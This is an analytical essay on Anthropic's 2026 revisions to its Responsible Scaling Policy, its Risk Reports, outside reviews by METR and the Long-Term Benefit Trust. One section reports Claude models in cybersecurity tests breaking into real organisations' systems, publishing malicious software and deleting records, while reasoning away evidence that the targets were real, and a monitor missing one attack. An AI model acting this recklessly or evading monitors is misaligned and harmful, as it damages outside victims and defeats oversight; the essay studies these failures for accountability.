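The most important safeguard to move from requirement to recommendation was protection of model weights against governments. RAND, an American research institute, grades such security on a scale up to level 5. Level 4, which Williams and Freund equate with the old ASL-4 security standard, would protect against theft by state-level attackers. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to reach at least level 4 before it trained or deployed a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Level 4 now appears only among the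 recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic's own plan for the same kind of model is to research unconventional security methods, keep central records of all its important development work, check Claude's behaviour systematically, and improve its attempts to break its own safeguards. These steps are useful, but none of them guarantees a particular level of security. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but writes that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

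The rewrite reduced Anthropic's commitments for future, more dangerous models but did not lower its existing safeguards. The company still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections or better against chemical and biological weapons, whatever other developers do.

The new policy also covers fewer risks. Williams and Freund point out that it omits nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as cyberattacks, which version 2.2 had listed as a risk to keep under assessment. Anthropic gave no reason in the new text, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic did narrow its definition of catastrophic risk, from thousands of deaths to harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Even so, the lack of a threshold for cyberattacks is odd, given how good Mythos proved at hacking that same year.

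Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with regular published Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them. By April it had met two. One was to launch its unconventional security projects, which is much easier than making them work. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

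Four smaller revisions followed. In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, a freedom it had always had, as every company does. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust some powers over outside reviews. In May it redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses that threshold if it can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Version 3.4, the latest revision, took effect on 8 July 2026.

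California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic addresses those rules through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) mentions this framework and counts such laws among the RSP's successes. The RSP itself remains voluntary, so the main penalty for removing a promise from it is damage to Anthropic's reputation.

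### When Anthropic says it would still delay

An appendix to the RSP lists commitments that depend on what competitors do. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
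| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | It will match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

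The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic makes no commitment to delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Karnofsky suggests that this is roughly the current situation, with some companies not far behind the frontier ready to treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If Anthropic delays while it has a lead and a rival catches up, it may resume work even if it still has no good argument that its model is safe.

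Both commitments to delay apply only when a model is highly capable at AI research. If a model less capable at AI research made biological weapons much easier to build, it would call for ASL-3 protections or better, but the appendix would not oblige Anthropic to delay it.

The rewrite also reversed the effect of uncertainty. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had to assume the model had. Under the new appendix, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and promises to use its best judgement when it is unsure.

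### The threshold for automated AI research

The main promises to delay depend on the threshold for AI research, and Anthropic has changed the definition of that threshold several times.

| Version | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025), lower threshold | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| 2.2 (May 2025), higher threshold | Cause a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling |
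| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Pass either of two tests: replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or contribute to a doubling of the pace of AI progress |

Effective scaling combines progress from more computation and more efficient algorithms. At the lower of the old thresholds, Anthropic needed ASL-3 security and a written case that it had reduced the danger from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. It no longer has to write that case, although Williams and Freund expect the Risk Reports to include some of the same analysis.

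On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower threshold, the ability to replace one junior researcher. It added that reaching the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed the threshold. Crossing it would not have required a pause, since Anthropic already had ASL-3 security in place, and the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. But the change left a wide gap between replacing one junior researcher and reaching the next threshold.

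Version 3.4 defines that line with two tests, and a model has to meet only one. The staffing test is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The speed test is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the normal pace, automation of research is plausibly a substantial reason, and the trend looks likely to bring still faster acceleration.

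Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. If developers use three times as much computation each year, and better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as useful, the effective scaleup is 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Two ordinary years produce a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so doubling the rate of progress means achieving an 81-fold scaleup in one year. An 18-fold scaleup in one year would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate (log 18 ÷ log 9).

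This test is demanding because, if computation still grew only threefold in a year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which ordinarily takes three years.

The speed test also compares progress with two baselines: the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained pace it observed before AI contributed much. If a chip shortage would have slowed progress from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace, because threefold annual growth takes two years to reach ninefold. The test would still not be met, because progress would be no faster than in the earlier period.

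Anthropic addressed a case like this in July. It argued that if progress is constant or slowing, there may be good reason to expect it to stay that way, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That fairly describes what the threshold measures, but a laboratory where AI does most of the research would be hard to supervise at any speed, and a model could do most of that work without being able to replace every researcher. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

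### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument in the policy concerns a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but anyone who cooperates alone loses. If one developer paused development to build safeguards and its rivals did not, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on frontier models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

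The argument is in tension with the race to the top. If Anthropic's conduct persuades rivals to be more careful, a pause might influence them too. If rivals would overtake Anthropic during a pause, they seem less responsive to its example than it usually suggests. Karnofsky would probably answer that rivals copy safeguards that are easy to adopt, and that regulators more readily require what companies already do. He may be right, but then the race to the top will tend to spread the easy safeguards and leave out the demanding ones that the most dangerous models need.

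The thresholds also turned out to be blurry. In 2023, Anthropic planned to use evidence that a model had crossed a clear line to persuade governments and other companies to act. In biology, its models soon passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them did not prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the question. Anthropic adds that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused under these conditions would seem to be raising a false alarm.

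Karnofsky also describes how the old policy affected people inside Anthropic. Staff understood the next thresholds to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the protection in time without pausing, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could therefore have done the company enormous damage. He felt great pressure to conclude that models were less capable, or safeguards stronger, than they might be. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

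This is a serious problem, and Karnofsky deserves credit for reporting it. But any burdensome promise gives a company a reason to deny that it applies yet. Anthropic could have kept the promise and let someone else decide when it applied. Karnofsky would still object, because he thinks the required pause would have been a bad idea even if an honest outsider had ordered it. His case therefore depends mainly on the collective action argument.

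Karnofsky's evidence about motivation is stronger. The ASL-3 rules against misuse pushed Anthropic to build classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers. Making these work took cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts that it would have happened without something like the RSP. The goal was hard but achievable. The ASL-4 requirements, however, were so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope for more time. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, in which a runner goes faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

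The Roadmap is supposed to supply achievable goals. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic about it but admits he cannot be sure embarrassment will motivate people as well as the threat of a halt did.

### What staff had told people

Karnofsky concedes that the old policy gave the impression of a binding promise to pause alone if necessary, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He argues that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that people should judge the revision on its merits.

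In remarks reproduced by Mowshowitz, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company. Some said that Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not achieve it. Karnofsky was an exception, he says, and had described the policy to him as a weaker kind of commitment.

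These are one man's recollections of private conversations, but some public evidence supports them. When a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when the company would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger quoted the pause commitment in full and replied that the critic plainly had not read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change. That is possible, but few people would have understood him that way, because the argument was about whether Anthropic would really stop.

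Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3, thinks Hubinger's comment is a poor example but agrees with the general complaint. In his view, the company's tone, much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself among those at fault. He also says the RSP played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. His account deserves more weight than those of the company's opponents because he gains nothing by admitting any of this.

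He also helps to date the change. Staff could read early discussions of something like version 3 in January 2025, and Karnofsky had been pushing for it for about a year when it came out. During that time Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2, and version 2.2 still opened by describing the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The early discussions were not a decision, and Mowshowitz has confirmation that the board approved the rewrite only shortly before its release. But in the meantime, people outside the company were relying on a promise that the person in charge of rewriting it considered a mistake.

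Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke its promises. He does not think it should have paused merely because it once said it would, and he is glad it announced the change before it had to act on the promise. He argues that a person can be right to break a promise and still owe something for having made it. Habryka agrees. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it, but that the company should answer for encouraging people to rely on it.

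Mowshowitz refuses to call the contents of the new policy commitments and suggests that Anthropic say it is "intending" to do things. He expects Anthropic to release models regardless of what safeguards are available, short of an obvious disaster. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. He said that stopping would help nobody if competitors were "blazing ahead", and that Anthropic would do at least as well as its competitors if all of them were transparently doing the right thing. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reports and goals, but feared that without a clear threshold for halting, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

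### GovAI's second thoughts, and the example to rivals

Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first, mainly because it dropped the pause commitment, but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and eventually use the escape clause, or drop it and openly explain why. They prefer the third because they think pausing would have meant falling behind, and relying on the clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding.

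They also found more in the new policy than they had expected. Anthropic had promised to assess models that it uses only internally and to explain why it goes ahead despite the risks, which no other frontier developer did in a structured way. The Roadmap set concrete goals, whereas ASL-4 had been barely defined. They liked the promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards.

They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so under the old policy would have caused a public outcry. They also still think an actual pause would have been a more credible warning to governments than a report that admits high risk while defending the release. They worry less than some critics because they never thought a pause was very likely.

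They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It could have made more promises that do not depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for safety work or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. If competition keeps it from being safer, they argue, it should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone.

They also fear that rivals will copy the removal of the pause commitment but not the policy's additions. Eleven other companies have published frameworks like the RSP, many of them modelled on it. If the developer with the best reputation for safety says that a promise to pause is unrealistic, the others have an excuse to drop theirs. Karnofsky hopes that other companies will adopt similar policies, and thinks they would lose little by doing so, since he does not believe any of them would have paused for long anyway.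 He accepts that companies could use the added freedom to do nothing, but expects outsiders to compare their reports and shame those that lag behind. That depends on how much the public cares, and people are less likely to notice that a report lacks substance than that a company has broken a promise to pause.

### Which criticisms survive the escape clause

From October 2024, the policy's escape clause meant that Anthropic no longer promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and even the 2023 version had an exception for emergencies. Critics who describe the policy as unconditional are wrong about the text, though Anthropic's own staff often described it the same way.

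The clause is a much weaker defence of what the company did in February 2026, because Anthropic did not use it. The clause applied only if a rival was passing a threshold with inadequate safeguards and putting the world at serious risk, and it required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation. Anthropic instead rewrote the policy without claiming that any rival had met those conditions. The new policy allows it to cross a dangerous threshold first, as long as others are close behind, whereas the old clause only allowed it to follow a reckless competitor.

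The clause also does not excuse Anthropic from its 2023 promise. An ordinary commercial race is not the extreme emergency that Anthropic described then, and the company had expressly refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as permission to build its own. For people who took jobs at Anthropic or defended it because of that promise, the important change came in October 2024, in a clause that the company did not list among its notable revisions. That change is harder to defend than the open retreat of 2026, though critics have said much more about the retreat.

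The complaint about misleading impressions also stands, since Karnofsky and Thomas largely concede it. Whether Anthropic was right to give up the commitment is a separate question that depends on how rivals and governments would have reacted to a pause, which nobody has tested.

The same experience should affect how much weight outsiders give the delays Anthropic still promises. Its board can change the RSP after consulting the Trust, and the company has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Karnofsky's year of effort suggests that large changes are slow in practice, but he wishes this one had been faster. A compulsory notice period of a few months would be a small burden on Anthropic and would give employees, customers and governments time to object before the company drops a promise.

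## Risk reports and the outsiders who check them

A Risk Report cannot stop a dangerous model by itself, which the pause commitment was meant to do. It can make up for the loss of that commitment only if outsiders can spot bad reasoning in the report and the company has to respond when they do.

### What a Risk Report must contain

Under the current RSP, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model, plus any internal model that Anthropic considers significantly more dangerous than those it has already reported on. If such a model appears between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis, within 30 days if the model is only used internally.

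For each threat, Anthropic must describe what its models can do, how they tend to behave, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. It has promised to admit when a model is significantly dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk because rivals' models already exist. It then has to explain why the benefits justify the risk, and to disclose lapses in its safeguards since the last report. If its case rests partly on marginal risk, it must also compare itself with competitors and describe what it has done to get governments to act.

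The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what it means for the models. The board and the Trust normally see it only afterwards, but they must approve it when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. So ordinarily the chief executive, who is responsible for Anthropic's revenue, also makes the final decision on whether its models are safe enough to sell.

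Anthropic may redact a report to obey the law, keep trade secrets, protect privacy or avoid helping someone do harm. It has to disclose each redaction and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full text. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance saw it, but Anthropic decided that some of the material had become too sensitive to share that widely in a company growing so fast.

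Outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so heavy that an outside safety researcher could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. A heavily redacted report on a model that made biological weapons much easier to build would not need an outside reviewer unless the Trust asked for one.

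The terms of a compulsory review are good, however. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust has to approve the choice. Anthropic can withhold almost nothing from the reviewer, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether its redactions were reasonable.

In practice Anthropic did not wait for the compulsory case to arise. METR reviewed parts of both reports that the company published in 2026.

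### The August 2026 report

The second of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August. It is 186 pages long and describes the company's models as of 15 July. Its longest argument is about misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, and focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

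Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm without anyone noticing. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances, and thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from either. If a model were secretly and severely misaligned in almost everything it does, Anthropic thinks the safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to work, so the argument depends heavily on its claim that this kind of misalignment is very unlikely.

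Anthropic gives four grounds for that claim: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the training these models received, and its alignment assessment, which examines how a model behaves. Anthropic judges that each ground alone makes hidden, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they make it "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent. A model that had learned to behave well whenever it suspected a test might make more than one of them unreliable.

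Overall, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. It listed four ways in which it could be wrong:

- The models may be better at acting covertly than it believes.
- Their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.
- They may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Misalignment that appears only in some circumstances may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

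The company also published Claude's own review of the assessment, but this will do little to reassure anyone who doubts that Claude is trustworthy.

The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The filters were part of the ASL-3 protections Anthropic had promised to maintain. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and that it retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than low. The post also says Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had become too good for its best tests to measure.

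Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first. He found a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic had not had to disclose, and he thought moderately better of the company as a result, provided it was not leaving out the worst. Anthropic's own policy did require it to report notable lapses, but few outsiders would have known if it had left this one out.

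### When Claude attacked real systems

Two weeks before the August report, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the testing company, Irregular, had left the connection open by mistake. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

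Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and found all three within a day. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything. In September Anthropic described a fourth incident, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
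|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs are installed, then used passwords or keys leaked by one victim to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
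| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

At first Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had written in its reasoning that the targets were simulated, and the company took this to be what the model believed. Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a passage Calvin quotes in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces. This explanation was convenient for the company because a misconfigured test can be fixed quickly.

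Anthropic soon moved away from it. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed two faults in the models as well as poor security. One was motivated reasoning, later renamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

As evidence, the September account describes tests in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited what it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the target was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the history were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model also admitted possible harm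 more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Anthropic has retracted only about half of the sentence it sent to Congress. It no longer treats the misconfiguration as the main explanation, but it still thinks the incidents would not have happened without it. It also found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to hide what they had done or worked with other agents. The half it still stands by is somewhat reassuring to people who worry about AI models scheming, but less so to the owners of the 15 systems that installed the malicious package.

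Representative Greg Casar had sent Anthropic questions about the incidents. Responding to its reply of 24 August, Casar (2026) complained that the company had withheld the logs and failed to answer most of his questions fully. Without the logs, he wrote, outsiders could not test Anthropic's assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the attacks. He also saw nothing to suggest that the company would ever have caught the incidents on its own.

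He had also asked whether Anthropic could now say that the three incidents were the only ones. The fourth incident, which nobody had noticed for about seven months, showed that it could not.

The September account met some of Casar's demands. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic also ran its own test of his point about safeguards, and found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three main attacks.

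The incidents also weaken the August report's claim about hidden misalignment. One of the four grounds for that claim is the alignment assessment, and Anthropic admits that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The incidents do not refute the claim, because Mythos 5 was recklessly pursuing a task someone had given it, and anyone who read the transcript could see that.

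One of the company's new monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the attack as having no real consequences. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is an improvement, but Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts the models' behavior on the real internet.

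### METR's verdicts

METR had doubted the checks before the incidents became known. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how reliably the alignment assessment would detect a problem.

METR was harsher about the part of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, even allowing for changes that METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make to the public text. The conclusion may still be true, but a Risk Report is meant to provide adequate support for it.

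METR's review of the misalignment argument in the August report followed on 20 October. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the argument was coherent but had no independent evidence about the models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic had read them.

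METR had much more access for its work on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But if METR is right, Anthropic may have missed when it should have become more worried.

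Readers cannot retrace how METR reached its conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, particularly for people who already think the race is too fast. METR could freely share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to read it. Outside review is supposed to make up for redactions in Anthropic's reports, but this review needed heavy redactions too, so the public has to trust METR's conclusions.

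The review was also slow. It appeared nearly four months after the date it describes, when Anthropic's next Risk Report could have been less than two weeks away.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

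METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

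These terms are clearly better than those of the October review, which Anthropic could have suppressed. They also restrict Anthropic more than the terms of the two November publications, which let it redact any non-public information. Whether the new categories stay narrow will become clear when METR wants to publish something that embarrasses Anthropic and that the company considers commercially sensitive.

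Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot dismiss them. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and it cannot stop a release. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that independent evaluation has no settled source of funding.

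Accenture, the consulting firm, is one of the new evaluators. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so it has more to gain than METR does from a finding that the models are safe. METR gets more access than Anthropic's other evaluators and has broader rights to publish.

OpenAI announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

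### Anthropic's marks for its own work

The Frontier Safety Roadmap does not provide for such examiners. Anthropic sets the goals, announces when it has met them and then sets new ones. It has to list any missed goals in its next Risk Report, and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. The only penalty for missing a goal is damage to its reputation. Williams and Freund note Anthropic's statement that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

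In April, along with the launch of its security projects, Anthropic marked as met a goal of writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. A goal like this is easy to grade because anyone with access can confirm that the report exists, but a report does not by itself make a model safer.

The red-teaming goal, which Anthropic marked complete in October 2026, is more ambitious. Red-teaming means attacking your own safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic wanted its internal team to become better at finding jailbreaks, or ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, combined. The goal is a result rather than an activity, and it compares the team with real competitors. But Anthropic runs the bounty programmes, employs the internal team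 and judged which did better. The RSP does provide for a yearly outside review, but that review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

The charge that Anthropic grades its own work is therefore mostly right about the Roadmap. It is less fair to the Risk Reports, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. But Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed the threshold that requires outside review, and METR's doubts about the early warning suggest that an independent judge might decide differently.

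Defenders reply that no rival discloses as much. This is a strong point about routine reporting, especially on internal models, where Williams and Freund saw no equivalent elsewhere. Anthropic has also volunteered embarrassing details outside its Risk Reports. In an August post, it revealed that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because doing so may teach a model to hide its thinking. It also said in the post that in the spring it had found faults in more than 10% of its training environments, and that some flawed ones had stayed in use because staff dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms.

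The reply is much weaker on the hacking incidents, where OpenAI was quicker. OpenAI disclosed its own failure first, which prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. By Casar's account, OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, quarantined the model involved in its incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that OpenAI had already published an independent review by METR when Anthropic was still planning one.

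Outsiders have learned a good deal about Anthropic from its disclosures that they would not have learned from the pause commitment, but disclosure gives them no way to turn an unfavourable review into a delay. METR found that the February report did not support its own conclusion about automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the text, but the RSP did not require the company to hold back a model in the meantime.

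## The Long-Term Benefit Trust and who controls the company

METR can publish its doubts about a model, but only Anthropic can withhold the model. Anthropic's board could require it to do so, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Critics have argued since 2024 that the Trust may be too weak to use this power against the company's wishes. Anthropic's October 2026 share-offering filing shows that they were partly right, though the people best placed to override the Trust are the founders and staff, not the outside investors the critics first had in mind.

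### How the Trust works

Anthropic designed the Trust as a stockholder that votes but has no stake in the profits. When Anthropic raised its Series C funding in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock. Only the Trust holds this stock, which lets it elect and remove some directors. An earlier version of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, had been in Anthropic's investment documents since 2021.

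The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. In an ordinary trust, the trustees look after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, in this case the same aim as Anthropic's charter. Because it has no beneficiaries who could sue, the trust agreement has to give someone else the right to enforce it.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped to draft the agreement, describes who has the right to take the trustees to court. The right belongs to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the stock for long enough, but not to members of the public. If the trustees did nothing while Anthropic released a dangerous model, only Anthropic itself and investors who stood to profit would have a clear right to sue them.

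The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their successors to one-year terms, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they do not gain financially when its models sell well.

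Between elections, the trustees can request any information or resources they reasonably need. Morley and colleagues list some exceptions, such as confidential customer data and requests whose cost would far exceed their value. The Trust also gets advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, gives two examples: handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and transferring most of the company's shares. Notice gives the Trust time to act through its directors but does not let it veto the action.

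The trustees' main tools are advice and the power to appoint and remove directors. The RSP adds a few powers, such as approving a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but otherwise the trustees have little direct say. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing expressly denies them authority over strategy and day-to-day management.

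### The trustees and their directors

Four of the five seats on the Trust had an occupant when Anthropic filed in October.

| Trustee | Background | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell | 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chairman of the Federal Reserve | June 2026 |
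| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist and member of JASON, a group that advises the US government on national security | October 2026 |

Shah is the only founding trustee left. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, left in April 2024 for a government post. The other two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, left later, when the Trust added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Cuéllar had also left by October.

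The Trust has appointed four directors.

| Director | Background | Appointed |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Chief executive of the software company Confluent | May 2024, resigned May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix, now Anthropic's lead independent director | May 2025 |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | February 2026 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 |

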